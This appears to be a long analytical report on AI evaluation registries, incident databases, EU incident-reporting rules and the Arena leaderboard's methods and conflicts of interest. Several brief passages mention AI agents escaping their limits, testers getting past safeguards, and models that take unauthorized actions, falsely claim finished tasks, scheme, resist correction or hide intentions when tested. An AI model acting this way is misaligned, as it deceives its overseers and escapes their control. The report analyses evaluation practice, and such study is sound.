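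Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for how often multiple reporters disagreed. Of the approximately 900 model-and-test combinations with several reporters, 7.2% had a gap above the threshold. But organizations had used the same metric in only 181 groups, so at most 181 of the combinations can have had directly comparable scores. Most of the other 92.8% apparently had no comparable scores, so the figure doesn't show that the reporters agreed in those cases.

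Two organizations can use the same test but report different metrics. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, one Stanford project reports the share of answers that were correct after the model reasoned step by step. The audit sensibly keeps that metric separate from ordinary accuracy, so two organizations can test the same model on the same questions without producing results that can be checked against each other.

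### Why a gap between scores may not be an error

When two organizations publish different scores for the same model, both may be right. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers had used different software to run the test. The repository keeps both scores as valid records, with information about how each was produced. Deleting one as a mistake would have hidden that the choice of software can change a score by almost 15 points.

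The audit found large gaps for newer models too. Three organizations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

Some of the disagreements may be errors in the audit itself. Its software has to match names such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to the same model. In samples of 200 names of each type, it handled 98.3% of model names correctly, but only 77.4% of test names and 86.7% of metric names. Treating two different tests as one can produce a false disagreement, while splitting one test into two hides real comparisons.

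Chance can also produce a gap between two testers' scores, especially on short tests. In the earlier 100-question test, the model had a 90% chance of answering each of the 50 easy questions correctly and a 20% chance for each of the 50 hard ones. If two testers each ran this test once with identical settings, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of five points, and the scores would differ by more than five points about 27% of the time. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, a gap of more than five points would almost never occur.

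Groups with more reporting organizations are also more likely to exceed the threshold, because the audit compares only the highest and lowest scores, and adding another organization can widen that gap but can't narrow it. The 51.9% therefore doesn't mean that half of these scores are wrong, or even that one organization in each of the 94 groups made an error.

A reader needs to know the settings to find the cause of a gap, but 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the details the audit required. The audit checked for two basic settings, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. For tests of AI agents, it also checked for details such as the limits on the run.

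Independent testers reported somewhat more of the basic test settings than developers did. Across 180 model-test combinations that both had reported, the independent results included 16.6% of these settings on average, while the developers' results included none. Having more than one evaluator may therefore improve detail a little, even when it doesn't settle which score is right.

Two testers who disagreed could find out why by swapping settings. Suppose one reports 60% and the other 75%. If the first gets about 75% with the second's settings, and the second gets about 60% with the first's, the settings explain the gap and neither score needs correcting. If each still gets its original result, the cause is more likely a different version of the model, a fault in one tester's software or a setting that neither recorded. But someone has to pay for the extra runs, and a registry that only collects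 scores can point out the gap but not explain it.

Swapping settings wouldn't reveal results that a developer never published. A single score of 72% looks the same in a registry whether it was the only result or the best of five. *Evaluation Cards* includes a field for linking to a plan that the testers registered in advance, which could help readers tell the difference, but the field was empty for all 635 tests in the audit.

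## Security of one store against several

Each additional organization that keeps a copy of a confidential record adds a place it could be stolen from, but also a backup if the other copies are lost. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the people who need it can reach it), and the best number of stores differs for each.

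Confidentiality hardly matters for a public incident database. Anyone can download the AI Incident Database, so a thief would gain nothing by breaking into it, and extra copies make its records harder to destroy. Confidentiality matters much more for reports that governments keep secret and for test questions and results that testers withhold. In the Antwerp example, the developer would eventually have to file five reports about one accident, leaving accounts of it in up to five places outside the company.

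### Copying records and splitting them

Suppose each store has a 2% chance of a breach in any year and the breaches are independent. A single store then has a 2% chance of leaking everything. If five organizations each keep a full copy, a thief needs to get into only one of them. The chance that none of the five is breached is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, so the chance that everything leaks is 9.6%.

If each of the five organizations holds a different fifth of the records, the chance of some leak is still 9.6%, but most breaches would expose only one fifth. The expected share that leaks is 5 × 2% × 1/5, or 2%, the same as for a single store. A thief would have to breach all five in the same year to get everything, and the chance of that is 0.02^5, or about one in 310 million.

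The table adds availability, assuming that each store is also out of reach 2% of the time, or about a week a year.

| | One store | Five full copies | Five separate fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that anything leaks in a year | 2% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Chance that everything leaks in a year | 2% | 9.6% | 1 in 310 million |
| Expected share of records that leak | 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that a particular record is out of reach | 2% | 1 in 310 million | 2% |

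Full copies provide the best availability but the weakest confidentiality. The second copy provides most of the availability gain, cutting downtime from a week to about three and a half hours a year.

Splitting records across several stores replaces a small risk of a disastrous leak with a larger risk of a limited one. This reduces expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of leaked records. For example, if each store has a 2% chance of leaking and harm rises with the square of the share leaked, the expected harm from five stores holding a fifth each is about 0.4% of the worst case, compared with 2% for one store. Harm may well grow this way for reports on how AI agents escaped their limits, because a thief with hundreds of them could see which methods work against several companies.

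Keeping several copies of a record makes tampering easier to detect. If somebody alters the only copy, there is nothing to compare it with. If two copies disagree, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which one is genuine. With three, the odd one out is probably the altered one. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of tampering, the chance that somebody alters at least two of the three is about 0.12%, and the changes would also have to match for the false version to look genuine.

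A keeper can get much of this protection without sharing the record by publishing a hash of it, which is a short code that a program computes from the text. Changing even one letter gives a different code, so anyone who later sees the record can check that it matches the published hash. If the record is very short, the keeper should add random text before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise discover a secret whole-number score from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities.

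### When the assumptions fail

Breaches are often not independent, because organizations buy the same software. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance that a flaw in shared software exposes all five stores at once, and each store has another 1% risk of its own. A single store's risk is still about 2%, but if each store holds a different fifth of the data, the chance that all of it leaks is now about 1%. Splitting the data would therefore halve the risk of exposing everything, whereas it would nearly eliminate that risk if breaches were independent. If each store held a full copy, the chance of a leak would be 5.9%, slightly lower than with independent breaches because some of the breaches would coincide.

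One large store may also have better defenses. It can afford staff to watch its systems day and night, which a small nonprofit or state office probably can't. If that cut its risk to 0.5% while five small stores had a 3% risk each, the expected loss would be six times higher with the small stores.

But a large store is also a more attractive target. If it faced ten times as many serious attacks as a small store and each was a fifth as likely to succeed, it would be about twice as likely to suffer a breach. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for AI incident reports.

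The arithmetic also assumes that a fifth of the records reveals a fifth of the secrets. This is reasonable if each store holds complete reports from a different country, but not if each holds a different part of the same report. Journalists pieced together the visa case from partial accounts, and a thief could similarly combine a stolen fragment with a public one.

Secret sharing can avoid this problem by splitting data into fragments that are useless until somebody has enough of them. In a three-of-five scheme, any three stores can reconstruct a record together, but any two fragments reveal nothing about its contents. If each store has a 2% chance of being breached, the chance that a thief gets at least three fragments is about 0.008%. If each store also has a 2% chance of being down, the chance that three or more are down at once, which would make the record unreadable, is the same.

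In theory, secret sharing therefore protects both confidentiality and availability better than a single store. But investigators need readable records every day, so someone has to reassemble them on a computer that a thief could attack. The method suits backups and old files better than a database in daily use.

### Breaches at Mozilla and CISA

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, keeps reports of security flaws in a tracker called Bugzilla and hides the serious ones until it has fixed them. In September 2015 it disclosed that an attacker had been reading hidden reports for at least a year. The attacker had the password of a privileged user, who had reused it on another website that was breached.

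The attacker opened about 185 hidden entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these flaws by the time the attacker saw them. The other ten remained usable for a while, one of them for 335 days, and Mozilla believes the attacker exploited one to collect private data from visitors to a Russian news site.

The number of people with access to a store can matter as much as the number of stores. If 200 people have access and each has a 1-in-2,000 chance per year of having their password stolen, the yearly risk is about 9.5%, almost the same as for five full copies. Mozilla responded by giving fewer people privileged access, limiting what each could do and requiring a second login step.

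In January 2024 an attacker broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. The attacker got in through a remote-access product from Ivanti that many other organizations also used. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the attacker took any.

The breach at the national cybersecurity agency shows that a large specialist store isn't necessarily safe, although 50 state offices running the same Ivanti product might have done no better. Congress had let the chemical security program's legal authority expire six months before the breach. Deleting reports once nobody needs them would reduce the damage from a breach, however many stores there are.

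### The dispute over a single EU entry point

European governments spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to centralize reports of cybersecurity and data incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, run a new single entry point for incident reports.

A bank that loses customer data in a cyberattack may have to tell both a financial regulator and a data protection authority. Under the proposal, it would report once, and the system would pass the report to every authority entitled to it. The Commission expected this to cut reporting by up to 80%, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU.

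Under the original proposal, ENISA could not have read the reports unless one of the underlying laws gave it access. But companies could have retrieved earlier reports and added to them. Slaughter and May noted in *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* that this implied ENISA would keep the data.

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the plan in their *Non paper*, an informal diplomatic document. They argued that putting 27 countries' sensitive reports in one place would make the EU more vulnerable if the security measures were inadequate, and that many services would depend on a process that might fail. The Italian outlet Agenda Digitale explains that a hostile state that broke in once could see weaknesses in infrastructure across the continent.

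The six governments also had objections unrelated to theft. Companies already trust their national response teams, which take reports and help them deal with attacks. Most companies operate in only one or a few member states, so an EU portal would simplify little for them. The governments proposed an ENISA website that would direct companies to the right place to report but store no reports.

The Commission had an answer to the security objection before Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, published the paper on March 6. Its slides of February 13, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), offered several ways of storing data. One was to have no central storage, which the Commission said would mean no single point of failure. Countries could connect their existing platforms and keep direct contact with companies. ENISA would have to test the system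 for each law, and the Commission would have to confirm that it was reliable and confidential before anyone had to use it.

Removing central storage would greatly reduce how much a thief could steal. Suppose an attacker goes unnoticed for two weeks. A store with five years of reports could lose all of them, while a portal that forwards reports without storing them would expose only those that arrived during the two weeks, less than 1% as many.

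The Commission's claim about a single point of failure is weaker, though, because the portal would still be one. If it went down, companies throughout the EU would need another way to meet their deadlines. An attacker who controlled it could alter or block reports before any national authority saw them. Direct filing with national authorities would be a sensible backup, but each country would then have to keep its own system working.

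The Commission also argued that one system would be cheaper. It estimated that ENISA would need €6 million for initial development, €500,000 for each additional law, and eight staff for maintenance. A national platform covering only two or three laws would typically cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up and need two to four staff. If all 27 countries had to build one, they would need about €4 million to €40 million and 54 to 108 staff in total. The difference would be smaller in practice because some countries already have platforms.

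### National entry points instead

The governments got most of what they wanted. A May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reduced ENISA's role to an information page that may not receive, transmit or store reports. Each country would set up its own entry point, where one report would reach all the relevant national authorities. More than a dozen member states backed this compromise, according to Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

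The Council's negotiating position, adopted on October 21, includes national entry points, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, but it isn't yet law. In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Parliament could still try to restore the EU-level entry point.

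Businesses that operate across borders would probably welcome that. In a joint statement, the software trade group BSA and other associations argued that a national approach would do little to reduce the burden on these businesses. The Council's May draft asks countries to make their entry points work together, but a company with an incident in four countries might still have to file four reports.

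AI Act reports don't appear to be covered. The Commission's proposal and the May draft both list the same five laws, on cybersecurity in important sectors, personal data, finance, critical services and electronic identity. Summaries of the October position also mention only cybersecurity and data incidents. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE, had called for the AI Act to be included.

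If an AI agent leaked personal data and also caused a serious incident, its developer might have to report the leak through a national entry point and report separately under the AI Act. Accepting AI Act reports at the same entry point would save some work, but it would put AI incident reports in the same systems as reports about power grids and banks.

Whether national entry points are safer depends on how the countries build them. If each of 27 national stores had a 2% risk of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 42%. Most leaks would involve only one country, but Germany has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, so its store could be much larger than average. A report held by three countries would have a 5.9% chance of leaking.

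Shared software could undo some of the benefit of separate stores. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June draft would have ENISA develop an open-source tool that countries could use for their entry points. This would help countries that can't afford to build their own, and outside experts could inspect the code. But a flaw in the tool could expose many national stores at once, which is the risk the six governments wanted to avoid.

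The paper's own proposal also involves some centralization, since it encourages countries to merge their national reporting channels where feasible. A single attack could then expose reports about a country's banks, hospitals and power companies. A national government may still prefer this arrangement because it can choose the defenses and staff itself.

### The Cyber Resilience Act platform

The EU already has one central portal for a narrower set of reports. On September 11, 2026, ENISA launched a platform under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, manufacturers must use it to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents.

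A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour report.

The manufacturer files through ENISA's portal but chooses a national response team, usually in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. That team receives the report first and forwards it to teams in other countries where the product is sold. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time. In exceptional circumstances, the manufacturer can limit ENISA to partial information until the national team releases the rest.

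This system takes in reports at a single point but sends them to several recipients, so it is only partly a central store. Restricting ENISA's copy makes most sense before a fix exists, when a stolen report could help attackers who don't yet know about the flaw. Once customers have installed the fix, the report is much less dangerous and more useful to share. But a report on a product sold throughout the EU could still go to 27 national teams, and restricting ENISA's copy would then reduce the risk only slightly.

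The portal could also be a bottleneck. Its first version has only a web form, so companies can't yet send reports directly from their own software. If the form were unavailable for most of a day, a manufacturer could struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline. If a manufacturer picks the wrong national team, its report may be invalid, and it would then have to file again.

A similar arrangement could work for AI incidents. A developer could file one report, a trusted authority could read the full account, and other authorities could receive a summary until the developer had fixed the problem. The authority that received the report first should probably decide when to release the full account, because a developer that could restrict its own reports indefinitely could hide embarrassing incidents as well as dangerous details.

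### Secret test questions and dangerous results

Evaluation registries have to keep some test questions secret because a model may learn the answers if they get into its training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions. If a fifth of the questions leak and the model memorizes their answers, its expected score rises to 68%, even though it is no better at solving new problems.

If five testers each hold a full copy of the same questions, one leak could spoil the test for all of them. With 500 questions, each tester could instead keep a different 100. If the sets were equally hard, a model that scored about 60% on four of them and 95% on the fifth would probably have seen the fifth before. Testers who shared a single set could not make that comparison.

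Each tester's score would be less precise, however, with a margin of error of about ten points either way instead of four. Averaging the five scores would restore most of the precision, but only if every tester published its result and used the same settings.

Questions can also leak when testers use them. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. A contract can forbid this, but the tester may have no way to check. Running the model on a computer the tester controls protects the questions better, but the developer then has to trust the tester not to steal the model.

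Even a leaderboard that shows only total scores can reveal answers. A developer could submit a set of answers, change one, resubmit, and see from the score whether the change was right. Limiting submissions makes this slower, and rounding the scores makes it harder.

Results about dangerous capabilities need protection because attackers could learn from them. A broad finding, such as that a model has become much better at hacking, is usually safe to publish and helps the public judge the risk. But the full record may show which methods worked and how the tester got past the model's safeguards. A registry can publish the model's name and version, the test date and a general result, and restrict access to the rest.

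Restricting the details makes errors harder to find, since outsiders can't check the settings. Giving a second qualified tester the full record would allow an independent check. If each store has a 2% chance of a leak per year, the second copy would raise the total yearly risk from 2% to about 4%. That seems worthwhile for a result that might decide whether a company releases a model. A fifth copy would add almost as much risk as the second, but its holder would probably find far fewer mistakes.

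## How a leading database or leaderboard gains influence

A database is dominant when it can set terms or definitions that others must follow in practice. Size can help, but a small database whose rules every researcher follows has more power than a huge one that nobody consults. One way to distinguish dominance from size is to ask who would have to change their own work if the database changed a rule.

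A researcher could measure a database's dominance by counting how many studies and products use its records, and how many apply its rules to records from elsewhere. Dominance also depends on how hard those rules are to refuse. An organization has influence but not dominance if people can easily ignore its rules.

### Whether AIM or AIID is dominant

*From Incidents to Insights*, a Cambridge study of how companies and officials respond to AI harms, compared the AI Incident Database (AIID) with AIAAIC and used only AIID because its data were the "most suitably structured for analysis". The researchers needed to know who built each system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. AIID has a field for each, and anyone can download the whole database. The comparison did not include the OECD's monitor, AIM, which has more than six times as many incidents as AIID.

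AIID also had a head start of about five years over AIM. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that by 2023 researchers had already used AIID to study software bugs, threats to AI systems and how different AI tasks fail, and one group had taught an undergraduate course with it. Most of them couldn't have chosen AIM because it was only just starting.

AIID's founder goes much further in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calling it "the world's standard measure of AI harms" (McGregor, 2026). McGregor also says AIID helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which then prompted work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, a European and an international standards body. McGregor has an obvious interest in promoting AIID, but the claim about the OECD is plausible because AIID came first.

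The OECD now has more influence than AIID over what counts as an incident, since its 2024 definition is the most widely adopted. AIM is the largest database, and AIID is probably the one that researchers have reused most. Neither database is dominant in the strict sense, because a researcher can still easily refuse its rules. A law could change that, because companies couldn't ignore a federal definition as easily as a database editor's. McGregor explains that H.R. 9333 would define a long list of terms, from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe".

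### How AIID's choices reach other people's findings

Several organizations can each set part of the rules a study follows, as in Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of AI incidents with corporate filings. Most of the 9,001 incidents came from AIM alone, but they counted them all by AIID's rule, which treats a harm and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident. They took the distinction between incidents and hazards from the OECD, the 24 types of risk from MIT's AI Risk Repository, and the definitions of a system's provider and deployer from the EU's AI Act.

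Allmendinger and colleagues chose not to use AIID's own labels for who was responsible. In one case, AIID lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta. The researchers instead wrote their own instructions and had a language model label every incident from its AIID record and the articles cited there. A few years ago, this would have taken a team of people months. As relabeling takes less work, a database's own labels probably have less influence, though researchers still depend on its choice of incidents.

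The counting rule could affect the study's main result, that half of the 1,901 incidents it matched to filings involved a type of risk the company never disclosed. Suppose 50 of 100 incidents involve undisclosed risks, and that one lawsuit follows each of five of those incidents and 20 of the others. Counting each lawsuit separately would give 125 records, 55 of them involving undisclosed risks, so the undisclosed share would fall from 50% to 44%. These figures are invented, but a drop is plausible because lawsuits give companies a financial reason to disclose a risk.

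The news media's choice of stories also affects the result. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. This is partly because so many people use their products, and partly because the study could include only companies that file with the US securities regulator. But Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that databases relying on media coverage also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

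Large companies disclose more. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had warned of the relevant risk beforehand in 54% of their cases, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. Those eight supplied about three-quarters of the incidents, so the overall figure was 45%. If they had supplied half, it would have been about 36%. Treating 45% as typical of all companies probably gives smaller ones too much credit.

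Editors' tags can affect a finding more directly. *From Incidents to Insights* examined official responses to AI failures and found them tagged for only 48 of AIID's 962 incidents. Editors started tagging responses in 2023, and they can tag a company's statement only if somebody submits it. Companies may therefore have responded to some of the untagged incidents.

Any work that uses AIID's totals, including the MIT AI Incident Tracker, depends on the decisions of AIID's editors. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a widely read annual report, used AIID to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. If the editors had filed 40 of those incidents as variants of earlier ones, the increase would have been about 30% for the same events.

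A newspaper and a database that draw on each other can also make a type of harm look well documented when much of the evidence comes from the same few journalists and editors. McGregor says *The Guardian* relied on AIID's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". The newspaper has been the largest source of AIID's news reports.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

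Arena has more power over the companies it ranks than AIID has over researchers. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. The Next Web (2026) calls its leaderboard the "de facto scorecard" for the most advanced models.

In its original form, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. Simply counting wins would favor models that faced weak opponents, so Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every AI model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

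P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Here *R*_A and *R*_B are the two models' scores. Models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance, and a 200-point lead gives 76%. Software finds the set of scores that makes the votes most likely.

This method can rank two models without a direct battle between them. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should lead C by about 200 points and win 76% of their battles. The prediction could fail if voters preferred A for coding but C for poetry. The method also assumes that the battles are a fair sample and that a chain of battles connects every pair of models.

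More votes make the scores more precise. The score of a model facing opponents of about equal strength has a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way after 1,000 votes and four points after 30,000. Splitting the same votes equally among four leaderboards would double each one's margin. This is a good reason to have one large leaderboard. Arena had collected 82 million votes by June 2026, according to the analyst firm Sacra.

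Scale also helps Arena find subtle biases that might not be detectable in a few thousand votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favored the answer on the left, and that models did better if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena adjusted the scores for both effects.

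### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. The team began investigating after Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to users less often than competing models.

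"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers tested several anonymous versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one's score. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The paper found no private tests by academic labs.

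To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That's true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise gives a developer that can publish the higher of two scores an advantage over one that submits a single version.

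The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this disappears as new votes arrive.

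LMArena's estimate looks reasonable as the effect of luck alone. The earlier best-of-several calculation gives about 14 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of battles instead of 50%. That difference is small but could change the order of closely matched models.

However, voters also like some versions of a model more than others, and the part of the gain that comes from this doesn't disappear. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena said that using early tests and data to fit models to what millions of people like is "a positive thing". This defense is fair if voters prefer better answers, but less so if they prefer flattering or confident ones.

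Developers also receive very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives, while one that relies on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data.

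LMArena says open models' real share was 40.9% and accuses the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper reports shares of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%. The two sides mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about which models to call open.

This data can be useful for training. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, not by Arena's voters. Rankings on the two have a correlation of 98.6%, but that doesn't prove the same training would raise a model's Arena score as much. The experiment is stronger evidence that developers can train for this style of test than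 of how many points they gained.

LMArena also denies favoring big companies. It says that any developer can test as many versions as LMArena has room for, and that it published this policy in March 2024. It also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But a policy open to everyone can still mostly help developers that know about it and have dozens of versions to test. Cohere's tests were partly for the study, so they don't reliably show what smaller developers normally did.

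### Changes to Arena's rules

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental Llama 4 model it entered was customized to appeal to human voters. Arena now lets a developer list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

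Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's current rules, as stated in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers can withdraw unreleased models and receive their scores privately; Arena doesn't stop a test of a public model once it has begun |
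| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several versions, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Remove open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model that Arena removes | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

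The last change fixes a serious gap that Singh and colleagues had found. Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models contained only 47. About 64% of the 205 were open models.

Arena's changes to how it selects models were more gradual. Under the September 2025 rules from LMArena (2025), a model appeared more often if it had a higher score or a wider margin of error. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, made the chances of selection "typically uniform" but still mentioned extra appearances for new and leading models. The current rules no longer mention extra appearances but still allow adjustments for "overall user experience".

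In July 2025, Arena also began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. This makes the scores fairer, but a company whose models appear in more battles still sees more prompts, and Arena still shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. It removes the mark after enough new votes. Arena had proposed a mark only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once, so the final rule covers more models. But the final rule doesn't set the number of new votes needed to remove the mark, which the proposal had put at 2,000.

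New votes correct for luck, because a version that won by chance will probably do worse in its next few thousand battles. But they will confirm a high score that came from tailoring the model to Arena, whether the developer picked the version whose style voters liked best or trained it on Arena conversations.

### Arena's owners and customers

Arena became a company in April 2025. The following month it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports a third round in October 2026, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

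Both firms have also invested in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. They may have sold some of these shares since. An investor with stakes in several rivals also has less reason to favor one of them, but a low ranking from Arena could still hurt one of the investor's other companies.

Arena has a more direct conflict because it earns money from companies it ranks. It launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025, and LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million the previous December. Sacra says customers pay according to how much testing they do. If those payments cover tests of private versions, limiting each developer to three private versions would cost Arena money.

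Arena's clients pay it, much as borrowers pay credit rating agencies, but Arena has less freedom to favor a client. Members of the public cast the votes, and Arena has published the software that turns them into scores, which makes it harder to raise a client's score unnoticed. But Arena decides which votes to discard, how often each model appears and what its newer rankings measure. Outsiders can only partly check those decisions because Arena releases only a fraction of its data.

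There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a score to please a customer or investor. Arena could reduce suspicion by publishing how much each developer pays and how many private versions each developer tests, but its rules don't require it to publish either.

### One company's definition of a good model

Arena's original ranking measures which answers people prefer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings reflect how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well models handle long, consequential tasks. This is a serious problem when voters can't check an answer. A user who asks about a drug interaction, for example, could easily prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one.

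The criticism applies less to Arena's newer rankings. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents based partly on what happens during real work, such as how often users download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. These measures also have flaws, and Arena keeps revising them.

For example, one Arena measure scored how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command. An agent that never made a mistake got no credit, because it had nothing to recover from. On October 12, 2026, Arena started counting failures per command instead, and it reports that many models' scores shifted. The new definition is better, and Arena explained the change publicly. But the change also shows that a company with a dominant leaderboard can alter which agents look reliable without asking the companies that built them.

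The stakes are higher for alignment, which roughly means whether a model does what people want without deceiving them or exceeding its authority. On October 8, Arena launched an Alignment Index that covers problems such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes Arena, in Spanish, as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe and aligned AI is, and that Arena was taking on that role. OpenAI's models led the preliminary ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

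Other researchers define alignment more broadly. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including manipulation, scheming and resistance to correction. Its scenarios are artificial, so a model might detect that it is being tested, while Arena uses real sessions. But users are unlikely to notice when a model hides its intentions well, and real sessions may rarely give a model a reason to hide them. If buyers and journalists came to treat Arena's index as the definition of alignment, developers would have less incentive to fix problems the index can't detect.

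A common ranking still has benefits. A small developer can appear in the same table as Google, and a buyer doesn't have to compare scores from ten companies that each chose their own tests. People can get these benefits from a shared ranking without using it for everything. A hospital could consult Arena to see which models its staff would enjoy using, and a separate medical test to see which ones give correct answers.

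### Whether rivals discipline Arena

Arena's closest competitors may not restrain it much. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a smaller platform of that name, with about 5.3 million users in August 2026, ten employees and $7.9 million in seed funding. Arena had about 10 million monthly visitors in June. Design Arena gets most of its revenue from AI developers and other businesses, so it has a conflict of interest similar to Arena's. If the two compete mainly for developers' business, a platform that strictly limits private testing could lose customers to the other.

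Leaderboards that don't depend on developers' money are more likely to publish an unwelcome result, but they can't easily replace Arena. A developer that does badly on Arena can point to another ranking where it does well, but it can't make customers stop looking at Arena. Arena can also test any public model and won't stop a test when a developer asks. As a result, Arena's definitions influence developers in a way that AIID's do not.

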